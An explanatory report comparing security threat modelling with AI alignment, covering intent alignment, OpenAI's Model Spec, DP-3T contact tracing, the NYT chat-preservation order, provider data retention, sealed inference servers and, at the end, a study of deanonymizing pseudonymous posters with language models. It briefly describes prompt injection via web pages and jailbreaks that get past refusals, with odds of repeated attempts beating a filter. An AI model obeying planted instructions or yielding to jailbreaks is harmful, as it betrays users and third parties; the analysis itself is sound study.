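# Security Threat Modeling and Alignment as Two Ways of Describing AI Harm

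## Threat models and alignment as descriptions of harm

Threat modelling and alignment are two ways of describing how an AI system can hurt people. Threat modelling comes from computer security and privacy engineering. An engineer identifies someone to protect and someone who might act against them, then works out how that person could reach them. Alignment comes from AI research and asks whether a system is pursuing what the people who direct it want, or something else. Both now apply to the same systems, mostly language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

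The two communities developed somewhat separately, much as their counterparts did in older industries. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuclear negotiators dealt with safety (accidents) and security (malicious actors) separately. Funders of AI research have made a similar division. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for defences against attack.

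Security engineers and alignment researchers can describe the same event differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a stranger how to make a poison. A security engineer will want to know how the stranger got past the refusals, while an alignment researcher will ask whether the model was trying to do what its developer wanted. They may disagree about what needs fixing even if they agree on all the facts.

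### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what needs protecting, for whom, against which adversary, and what that adversary can know and do. For example, suppose a hospital lets patients ask a chatbot about their test results. The results need protecting, and the patients are the protected party, the people whose interests the threat model defends. The adversary might be a man who wants to read his ex-wife's results. He has his own patient account and can send the chatbot any messages he likes for as long as he likes, but he can't get into the server room. If any of these details changes, the right defence may change too. Stronger patient passwords, for instance, would not stop a nurse with a staff login.

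The security researcher Asokan, in *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, gives a checklist for machine learning. It starts with who the adversaries are and what they want. It then covers what they know about the training data, whether they can look inside the model ("white box") or see only its answers ("black box"), how many queries they can make, and whether they can adjust each query based on the last answer. Asokan also separates malicious adversaries from "honest-but-curious" ones, a security research term for parties that run the system exactly as promised but try to learn whatever they can from what passes through it.

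Such a party counts as an adversary because, in security threat modeling, the term covers any party whose actions a design must withstand, whether or not that party intends harm. This is why privacy engineers often list the operator (the organisation that runs a service on a model and can see or change how it works) as an adversary without believing it is malicious.

The attack surface is every point at which an adversary can reach or influence a system. Machine learning systems have many such points. Asokan draws the pipeline from the owners of the training data, through outside software libraries and the company that trains the model, to the client who sends it queries, and asks where in it the adversary is. Someone who tampers with a road sign can make a car misread the speed limit, and a customer can send a model enough queries to build a copy of it. When a language model browses the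 web, every page it reads is part of the attack surface, because a stranger can plant commands there. This technique is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists such hidden instructions among the ways a model can end up with the wrong objective.

Security engineers conventionally assume that the adversary knows everything about a system except its secret keys. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even when the enemy has captured the machinery, provided the key stays secret. Designs are hard to keep secret because documents leak, employees change jobs, and a patient outsider can reconstruct a good deal by watching. A design may also take years to replace, whereas a stolen key can be replaced in minutes. For a chatbot, the rule means assuming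 that the attacker knows there is a filter, knows roughly how it works, and may have built a copy to practise on. Asokan lists "adaptive adversaries" among the field's sloppy phrases and refers to Kerckhoffs, presumably because any adversary who knows the defence will adapt to it.

### Worst case and average case

Security engineers demand that a defence hold against every adversary in a stated class. This is a different standard from the one people apply to most products. An engineer worried about ordinary faults estimates how often the thing fails on the sort of input it will usually meet, whereas a security engineer looks for the most damage that anyone in the class can do:

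average case: the expected value of loss(x), with x drawn from ordinary use

worst case: the maximum of loss(x), with x chosen by any adversary in the class

A filter's failure rate on a single request can be far lower than an attacker's chance of eventually getting through, and the attacker may need only one success. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 200 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and it reaches 50% by the 69th attempt. If the filter stopped 99.9% of harmful requests, the attacker's chance over 200 attempts would fall to about 18%, but automating the work and making 2,000 attempts would raise it to about 86%.

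The weak assumption here is that attempts are independent. Two hundred near-copies of the same message may well all fail together, so the calculation overestimates the chances of an attacker who simply repeats himself. It underestimates those of an attacker who learns from each refusal. In the extreme case Qi and colleagues describe, a failure that ordinary users trigger by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. A long record of past failures is little help in predicting what he can do. They give this as the reason security people prefer worst-case reasoning, while people who work on accidents can rely largely on probabilities.

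The same safeguard can therefore work well against accidental harm and poorly against attackers. Safeguards are measures that stop a model or its users from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Qi and colleagues note that training models on human feedback has reduced accidental harm, but that attackers easily get around it with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. They want researchers to report the two results separately, so that failure under attack does not discredit a measure that works well enough in ordinary use. They also defend jailbreak research against the complaint that the bomb recipes jailbroken models produce are too naive to endanger anybody. They argue that a broken guardrail is itself a security failure, and worth studying before models can provide anything more dangerous.

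The class of adversaries has to have limits, because no design can stop someone who can rewrite the model at will or bribe the entire staff. Choosing those limits takes judgement. Kulynych (2023), in *Challenging the Assumptions*, criticises security tests for models that work on tables of data, which are common in high-stakes decisions. These tests mostly define the adversary by the geometric distance he moves an input, whereas a real adversary has costs and hopes for a gain. A loan applicant can round his age down for free, but may need a forged payslip to double his stated income. Kulynych would include those costs in the threat model.

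People can also cause trouble without being attackers in any serious sense. Qi and colleagues mention Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as a case where casual users feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. They treat this as a grey area between accident and attack. The case is less ambiguous if adversaries need not mean harm, because bored users then count as adversaries whom the designers of a public chatbot should expect.

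### Intent alignment

Threat modellers can largely ignore an adversary's motives and concentrate on what he can do, whereas alignment research is about the machine's motives. Many later discussions start from the definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), which says that an AI system A is aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano used a more specific name for this property, intent alignment. He calls H the operator, which can be confusing because the company that runs a chatbot and the person who gives it instructions are often different parties. A clearer term is "principal", the economists' word for someone on whose behalf another person acts. Here it means a person or organisation whose instructions a model is meant to follow.

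Christiano intends the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, A does not meet the definition, because H wants oranges and A is not trying to get them. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to get whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is, so Christiano calls A aligned.

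An aligned assistant can therefore still cause a lot of harm. It can misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect because it does not know enough about the world, or fail to see that H would mind. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant but not, in Christiano's sense, a more aligned one. He defined the term narrowly on purpose, because working out what is right, or what people really want, seemed to him less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

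Christiano also left containment, the isolation of a model from systems it is not meant to reach, out of his definition of alignment. He had earlier used "the control problem" to cover any way of coping with a machine whose preferences might differ from its operator's, including locking it in a very secure box. Alignment is the narrower project of making sure that the preferences don't diverge. A security engineer might start with containment, but an alignment researcher in Christiano's sense has to treat it as a solution to a different problem.

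Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and that one cannot simply infer a system's motive from the objective its makers trained it on. He notes that evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to have as many descendants as possible. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. A charge of misalignment (the pursuit of ends, or the use of means, that a model's principals did not intend) therefore rests on a claim about the model's intentions and its principals' intentions, and either may be hard to establish.

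An AI's actions also affect people other than its principal, H. The standard example of misalignment, which Christiano gave on the podcast, is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. That example has no bystanders because the principal is all of humanity, but real principals are only part of humanity. Let U(a) be the value of an action a to the principal, and L(a) the loss it inflicts on people whose interests are not included in U.

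The model picks the action a* that maximises U(a).

If two actions a and b have U(a) = U(b) + ε, L(a) = M and L(b) = 0, the model picks a, no matter how small ε > 0 is or how large M is.

So for any proposed limit on L(a*), there is a choice in which a perfectly aligned and perfectly competent model exceeds it.

The principal may care about other people. We can write U = V − λL, where V is what the principal gets for himself and λ is the weight he gives to other people's losses. If λ is positive, the model will choose a over b only if the gain in V is bigger than λM, which caps the loss at that gain divided by λ. The cap rises without limit as λ approaches zero. If λ is negative, because the principal wants others hurt, the model will look for ways to hurt them. The guarantee to third parties (people affected by a system who are neither its operator nor its users) therefore depends on the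 principal's values, and Christiano's definition doesn't rule out a harmful principal.

### Obedience with limits

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines alignment differently from Christiano. It calls an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and says that an assistant asked to help build a bomb should politely refuse. That refusal is aligned by Anthropic's definition. By Christiano's, it is misaligned if H is the user, but aligned if H is the company that wanted the model to refuse.

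Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their formula conflict, since helping a user can mean harming somebody else, and that the best behaviour will involve a compromise. They add that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures, and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. The formula includes harm to third parties but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

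OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks the sources of instruction in what a security engineer would recognise as a permissions system. At the top are root rules, which come only from the document and the policies under it, and which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then those of users, and finally guidelines that contextual cues can override. (OpenAI calls the businesses "developers". This report calls them operators and uses "developer" for the organisation that trains a model.) Text from a web page or a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

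The root rules are mostly prohibitions. In the notation above, the model now maximises U over only the permitted actions, so the loss to outsiders is at most the worst that a permitted action can cause. This limits harm if the list of prohibitions is good and the model keeps to it under pressure, such as the 200 attempts by the attacker discussed earlier.

OpenAI also listed "harmful instructions" as one of its three categories of risk, alongside misaligned goals and execution errors. This category covers harm that a model causes simply by following what users or operators tell it. But in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. It argues that if models used the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be judging morality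 on a very broad scale.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these are faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should grasp what people actually want rather than follow their words to the letter, and that most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company made the change because models now take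 more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions do not cover.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same. One change directly concerns third parties. OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz was sorry about the change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

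OpenAI also redrew its list of risks. According to Mowshowitz, the sources of harm are now manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or operators. This is quite close to a list of adversaries, but it omits OpenAI itself, which writes the root rules. The company does bind itself elsewhere. Its red-line principles, in the 2025 text that Mowshowitz found unchanged, include promises that its models will not serve mass surveillance and that it will safeguard people's privacy in their dealings with AI. These promises concern the company's own conduct, so training a model more successfully does not enforce them. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the document is stronger evidence of what the company intends than of what its products do.

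### Sorting harm by intent

Because the two traditions cover many of the same harms, several people have tried to separate them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) does so by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. It defines security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, which preserves the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Alignment falls under safety, since a misaligned system can go wrong without an attacker. The paper lists three elements of security: a valuable asset, an adversary who acts intentionally, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

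A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the division between accidents and attacks. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the two match. This detects accidental errors, but Eve can alter the message deliberately and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The two problems call for different tools and usually different experts.

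This is a sensible way to divide research work, and Lin and colleagues do not treat the halves as independent. If an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, a security failure has caused a safety failure. A model that accepts what it reads too readily has a safety flaw that an attacker can exploit.

An operator can also harm people through a system that works as designed. Suppose a company offers free counselling by chatbot in order to sell what people confess to life insurers. The model draws people out, summarises their troubles accurately and files the summaries under the right names, and some of those people later find that they cannot get insurance. By the two definitions, the service is safe, because the company intended the outcome, and secure, because nobody attacked the data, the algorithms or the operations and no outsider saw a file without the company's permission.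 It is also intent-aligned if the company is the principal.

One could object that Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries, but an insider usually means someone who betrays the organisation, and here the organisation itself is acting. A better reply is to treat the confessions as an asset that belongs to the users, which makes the operator the adversary. This reading has some support, since Lin and colleagues place the privacy of patients' data under security when they discuss healthcare. But it fits the rest of their scheme badly. The assets they list are mainly things a company would own, such as the model, proprietary data and computing infrastructure, and their adversary gets in by exploiting a weakness. The operator of the counselling service doesn't need to do this because it already has access to the confessions.

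A company that foresees the harm and proceeds for the money is not, strictly speaking, aiming at harm, so the harm could also be called "unintended" and the case classed under safety, alongside software bugs and bad training data. But that classification would depend on the company's state of mind, which outsiders can seldom observe and which makes no difference to the person without insurance.

In the example of Alice's message, the problem is Bob. If he sells the message, neither a checksum nor a secret key helps Alice.

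Qi and colleagues can accommodate the case more easily because they separate two questions that Lin and colleagues combine: whether the harm runs from the system to the world or from the world to the system, and whether anybody is causing it deliberately. Their scheme has a category for deliberate harm to the world, which covers the counselling service, but they put little in it. They mostly treat deliberate harm as the work of outside attackers, and harm to the world that does not begin with an attack as accidental. Neither paper is really about the honest engineer with a dishonest employer, so anyone who wants to describe such harm cannot begin by asking whether there was an accident or an attack. This omission does not refute either paper.

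It is more useful to ask whom the design protected and from whom, and whose intent the system followed. Threat modelling addresses the question of protection and alignment research addresses the question of intent, and the answers can lead to different conclusions. At the counselling service, the company protected its files from thieves, but nobody protected the users from the company, and the model did what the company wanted throughout.

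## Keeping chatbot conversations from the company that runs the chatbot

The users of the counselling service needed protection from the company, and privacy engineers regularly design for that situation. Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz wrote a series of papers on "engineering privacy by design" that developed the basic rule that users should have to trust other parties as little as possible. The most important of those parties is usually the operator. It may be honest today, but someone can buy or hack it, and a court can order it to hand over whatever it holds.

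The better-known principle is data minimisation, collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), the abstract of a talk by Diaz, calls it a necessary first step and gives two examples. An electronic petition can show how people voted while hiding who they are. A road-toll system has to know who its drivers are to bill them, but it can hide where they went. As Troncoso pointed out in a later lecture, the toll company needs only the amount to bill. A box in the car can add up the charges and send the total, with a cryptographic proof that the driver hasn't cheated.

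*Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020) traces how the emphasis moved from minimising data to minimising trust. The change matters because the same data can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, as software for tracing infections during the COVID-19 pandemic shows.

### DP-3T

In early 2020 several governments wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The simplest way is for every phone to report its encounters to a central server, but whoever runs that server has a record of who meets whom. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a protocol, DP-3T, that avoids creating this record. The SPRING lab at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, contributed to it along with groups from across Europe.

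The cheapest of the three versions works as follows. Each phone picks a secret random number, called a seed, and replaces it every day with a new one computed from the old:

SK_t = H(SK_{t−1})

Here SK_t is the seed for day t, and H is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone who learns Tuesday's seed can therefore work out Wednesday's but not Monday's. From the day's seed the phone derives a set of identifiers:

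EphID_1 ‖ … ‖ EphID_n = PRG(PRF(SK_t, "broadcast key"))

PRF and PRG are standard functions that stretch a secret into a long string, which looks random to anyone who doesn't have the secret. The phone cuts the string into 16-byte pieces and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, each for a fixed period. With 15-minute periods, it needs 96 pieces a day. A stranger with a Bluetooth receiver picks up a new piece every 15 minutes and can't tell that the pieces come from the same phone.

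Nearby phones store each identifier they receive, with the signal strength and the day. These records never leave the phone, which deletes them after 14 days.

If a user tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload. The user's phone sends the server the date of the user's first contagious day and the seed for that day. The phone then discards that seed and starts from a new random one, so that nobody can use the published seed to track the user afterwards.

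The other phones regularly download the published seeds, recompute the identifiers and look for them in their own records. A phone that finds matches estimates how long and how close the contact was, and displays a warning if the result is above the health authority's threshold.

The server receives no information about who met whom, where anyone was, or who got a warning. Troncoso and colleagues trust it to stay online and to pass on reports without adding or removing any, but they call it "untrusted" for privacy. Someone who seized it would find a list of random numbers and dates. The server could still see the network address of a phone that uploads a seed. All phones send dummy uploads to confuse outsiders who watch the traffic, but these don't hide a real upload from the server.

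The adversaries in the threat model are the people who run the server and write the app, along with states that can issue subpoenas. The developers could change the app to collect more data, but Troncoso and colleagues make one large concession by assuming that they won't, because somebody would notice.

Distrusting the server also made infected users less private. Once a patient's seed is public, anyone can tell which identifiers came from the same phone. A neighbour who had modified his app to record exact times could compare the published identifiers with his memory of whom he saw and when. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concluded that DP-3T reveals too much about infected users, and cited the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralised systems allow new attacks on privacy.

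A second version of DP-3T stops people from linking a patient's identifiers together. It uses an independent seed for every period, publishes the identifiers only in scrambled form, and lets patients leave out times they want to keep private. But it needs 2,880 bytes per patient instead of 36. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, each phone would have downloaded about 17 megabytes a day instead of 0.2. The neighbour with the modified app can still learn when he was near an infected person and may work out who it was. And no version can protect a patient whose contact saw only one person that day, because the contact can infer from the warning who was infected.

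### Function creep

Troncoso and Lueks compare DP-3T with NTK, a system proposed in Germany for the same purpose, in *Designing for Data Protection*. In NTK, the server knew which numbers belonged to which user, and people who tested positive uploaded the numbers they had received. The operator could have worked out patients' social contacts, and the police could have asked for a suspect's numbers and used Bluetooth receivers to track him.

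NTK and DP-3T hold much the same contact data across the whole system, but NTK stores it on a server while DP-3T leaves it on people's phones. Troncoso and Lueks conclude that data minimisation alone doesn't distinguish the designs. They prefer to ask whether the technology itself prevents anyone from using the system for another purpose, regardless of the operator's policy.

This guards against function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. Germany's Luca app gave health authorities the names and phone numbers of people who had visited the same venue as a contagious person, and the police also used it to find visitors. Singapore's police also gained access to contact-tracing data. In Australia, a leak from a comparable check-in system revealed the locations of defence sites and domestic violence shelters. People proposed other uses for the DP-3T apps, such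 as enforcing quarantine, but these would have required data the system didn't collect.

Chatbots are a harder case because a language model has to process a question to answer it, whereas DP-3T's server needs only meaningless numbers. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read, but it needs careful optimisation for each task, and the big chatbots don't run on it. The operator's servers therefore handle the text in readable form. Most providers also keep the text afterwards, although answering the question doesn't require it.

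### The court order on deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. The question is reasonable, since people who use a chatbot to get around a paywall may well delete those chats afterwards.

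According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely. This applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and to most customers whose software uses OpenAI's models through the API. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI didn't store their conversations.

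OpenAI argued that the order broke its privacy commitments, but district judge Sidney Stein rejected its objections. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein suggested the company's own user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a deal between the parties. OpenAI still had to hold chats it had already saved from April to September, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which Willison (2025) describes as flagged in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored chats.

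The parties also fought over how many chat logs OpenAI should hand over. The Decoder reported that the company offered 20 million and the Times wanted 120 million. OpenAI estimated that preparing the smaller set would take about 12 weeks and the larger set about 36 weeks. Its expert called 20 million a statistically valid sample. The Times wanted to show systematic infringement and trends over time.

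They settled on a sample of 20 million conversations. But in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A Ukrainian account of the motion, Sizov's (2026) *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, adds that OpenAI allegedly blacked out so much of the sample that the court found it unusable. The plaintiffs also say that before the lawsuit OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it used to measure infringement. If that is true, OpenAI was searching users' chats for its own legal purposes while citing their privacy as a reason not to let the plaintiffs do so. As of early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on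 the main copyright claims, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

A threat model like DP-3T's would have covered the preservation order. The court was an adversary in the technical sense, even though it meant users no harm. Its order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats, but did not affect customers whose arrangement with OpenAI meant their chats were never stored. The exemption for Enterprise is weaker evidence that not storing chats protects them, since the judge chose to leave those customers out.

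ChatGPT's behaviour did not cause the problem, because a model that did exactly what its users and OpenAI wanted would have left the same logs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by proposing an "AI privilege" comparable to the confidentiality of talking to a lawyer or doctor (VentureBeat, *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*). Such a privilege might have stopped the plaintiffs, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from reading the chats or training on them.

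### What the providers keep

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared four big providers' rules for consumer chatbots in September 2025. All four trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out.

| Provider | How long it kept chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opted out of training | Flagged chats up to 2 years and their safety scores up to 7; chats with user feedback up to 10 |
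| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Up to 30 days after the user deleted them | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default | Chats seen by human reviewers up to 3 years, even after deletion |
| xAI (Grok) | No standard period in the comparison | Data already used in training stayed in the model |

Businesses generally got better terms than consumers, who could also lose some protection without noticing. An OpenAI user who had opted out of training but clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer let the company train on the whole conversation. A "temporary" ChatGPT conversation could stay on OpenAI's servers for 30 days.

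The policy in Anthropic's row was new. Until that month, the company had not trained on consumer chats unless users submitted them, and its standard retention period was 30 days. Users who had chosen Claude for its privacy policy had until 28 September to object to the new one. Anthropic announced the change and offered a choice, so this wasn't a betrayal, but it shows that a company's current privacy policy guarantees little about its future one.

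Other companies may also see the conversations. Kostova and colleagues point out that firms now build software from other firms' services, so users have to trust each of those firms too. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

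### Servers that lock out their owner

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to process by itself. The design treats Apple's own staff as potential adversaries. Apple set five requirements:

- Stateless computation. The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees. The technology has to enforce the rules, so that they don't depend on a policy or on outside components.
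- No privileged access. Apple's engineers have no way to get at user data, even when they are fixing an outage.
- Non-targetability. An attacker can't go after one particular user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers can check that the software on the servers is the software Apple has published.

The last requirement depends on a check that the phone makes before it sends anything. Apple records a fingerprint of each release of the server software in a public log, which it can add to but can't edit without detection. When a server starts up, a security chip computes the fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs it together with the server's encryption key, a process called attestation. The phone checks that the signature comes from genuine Apple hardware and that the fingerprint is in the log. It then encrypts the request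 so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. A form of digital signature lets the phone show that it may use the service without identifying its owner. An Apple employee who had tampered with one server would therefore find it hard to direct a particular person's requests to it.

DP-3T had to rely on somebody noticing if the developers changed the app. Apple addresses this weakness with a log that makes changes to the server software visible, and a phone won't connect to a server running code that isn't in the log.

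Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the security chip, controls the certificates that identify genuine hardware, and writes the phone software that does the checking. A fingerprint in a log proves that the running code matches the published code, but not that the code is safe, so someone competent has to read it. Apple gives researchers software images and tools for this and pays for reports of serious flaws. Users also have to trust the relay company not to combine its records with Apple's.

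Meta and Google followed in 2025. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI to summarise messages that WhatsApp encrypts from phone to phone so that Meta can't read them. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Both use attestation and outside relays, much as Apple does. The systems differ mainly in whom the user has to trust. Apple designs its own server chips. Meta relies on AMD's processors and Nvidia's graphics chips. A flaw or a stolen key at either supplier could undermine the service, but Meta can't forge the suppliers' attestations by itself. Google combines its own AI chips with AMD processors. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, which is useful, but less so to outsiders than being able to inspect the software themselves.

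Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly sealed processors, for example by timing their operations or by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. Chip makers often exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That makes sense for a bank that rents computers in a distant data centre and worries mostly about hackers, but it's less reassuring when the adversary is the operator, who has physical access to the machines. These services make spying by the operator much harder and more likely to be discovered, but not impossible.

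### Data collected before the first answer

Sealed servers protect what users type, but they don't protect people whose personal information was in the model's training data, many of whom have never used a chatbot.

Four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, spent three years investigating OpenAI's handling of personal information after a complaint in April 2023. The OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) summarises their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information without adequate safeguards against training on it. The information could include people's health conditions and political views, and details about children. They also found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent and had released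 ChatGPT before fully dealing with privacy risks it knew about.

The regulators agreed that the complaint was well founded but disagreed about whether OpenAI had resolved it. The federal commissioner considered it conditionally resolved, because the company's new measures would significantly reduce the remaining risk. The commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia considered it unresolved, because their laws require consent for the scraped data and OpenAI has no way to get that consent. Quebec's regulator agreed with them on consent, but found that OpenAI had conditionally resolved the complaints about its purposes, its accountability and individual rights.

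OpenAI says it has retired the older models and now uses a filter to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also promised further changes, including clearer notices that it may review chats and train on them, and quarterly reports to the regulators until the changes are complete.

Some findings concern what ChatGPT told people, such as false statements about individuals. But the findings on collection and consent would stand even if the model had never answered a question. A threat model can describe the data collection fairly easily. The protected parties are the people whose details were on the web, and the adversary is a developer who can copy any public page. The collection is much harder to describe as misalignment, because OpenAI gathered the data before there was a model that could have had the wrong intentions.

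A serious argument for the federal commissioner's approach, which looks at the remaining risk, is that information does no harm if nobody can get it out of the model. This argument is little help under a law that makes the collection itself wrongful, and it depends on the information reliably staying inside the model.

### Abuse, improvement and discreet models

Providers have good reasons for keeping logs. They use them to find bugs, improve their models, catch people who misuse the models and, in some cases, spot users who may be a danger to others. Kostova and colleagues admit that privacy technology gets in the way of debugging and testing. Engineers who can't see the data have trouble working out what went wrong, and dummy messages sent to confuse an eavesdropper also mislead the engineers.

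The argument from abuse is the stronger of the two. In the earlier example, an attacker who makes 200 attempts against a 99% filter has an 87% chance of getting through. If the operator can see that the attempts come from one account and closes it after the tenth, that chance falls to about 10%. An operator whose service stores nothing and can't link requests to each other can't do this, because the attempts look the same as requests from 200 different people. Protecting users' conversations from the operator may therefore make it harder for the operator to stop abuse.

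The operator can close the account without keeping five years of everyone's conversations. It needs only a count of refused requests, which it could store without the text. Cryptographers have also designed anonymous tokens that limit how many requests one person can make. An attacker can get around a simple count by opening twenty accounts, and the operator may well need to compare what those accounts write to catch him. But it could compare only flagged conversations.

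Improving the model is a weaker reason, mainly because it sets no obvious limit on what data to collect. Troncoso and Lueks complain that companies add "improving customer experience" to the purposes of almost any product, even a torch app, and then collect whatever might conceivably help. DP-3T's designers faced a similar but more sympathetic request, since epidemiologists could have used the contact data for research. They kept research out of the system's purposes and treated data sharing as a separate question. A chatbot company could do something similar by asking for volunteers, as Anthropic in effect did until September 2025. It would get less data, probably from an unrepresentative group.

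Alignment researchers can instead reply that a well-trained model can itself be discreet. Mireshghallah and Li include "privacy-aligned post-training" among the technical measures they recommend. Such a model would decline to look up a stranger's home address, and when reading someone's email to book a flight, it would not pass medical details on to the airline. This discretion is useful because models make more of the decisions about where information goes as they do more on people's behalf, and no encryption scheme can make those decisions for them.

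A model's discretion protects users much less from the company that runs it. Mireshghallah and Li's classification of privacy incidents describes the model as "not directly involved" when stored chats leak through the provider. The company can read the logs without using the model. If the counselling service told a discreet model to pick out the clients with a history of depression, the model might refuse, but the company could still search the files for the word "depression".

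## Identifying pseudonymous people with language models

Personal information can be found on the public internet as well as in a company's files. People write online about their illnesses, employers and divorces under pseudonyms. A stranger can ask a language model who wrote the posts, and the answer can harm the writer even if they have never used a chatbot.

Removing names has long been a weak way to hide people's identities. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched some of the film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on IMDb. But attacks like these needed structured data or an investigator who could work for hours on one target. Most people who post under pseudonyms aren't worth that much effort, and this protected them fairly well.

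*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests how much of that protection is left. The attacker has one person's profile, drawn from public posts, and a large set of candidates. He either names the candidate he thinks is the same person or abstains. He might be trying to identify the person behind an account, find the anonymous account of someone whose name he already knows, or link several accounts belonging to one user. He doesn't hack anything or see any private data. The protected party is the person who wrote the posts, and the adversary is anyone with a modest budget and access to ordinary commercial models.

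### Testing the attack without exposing anyone

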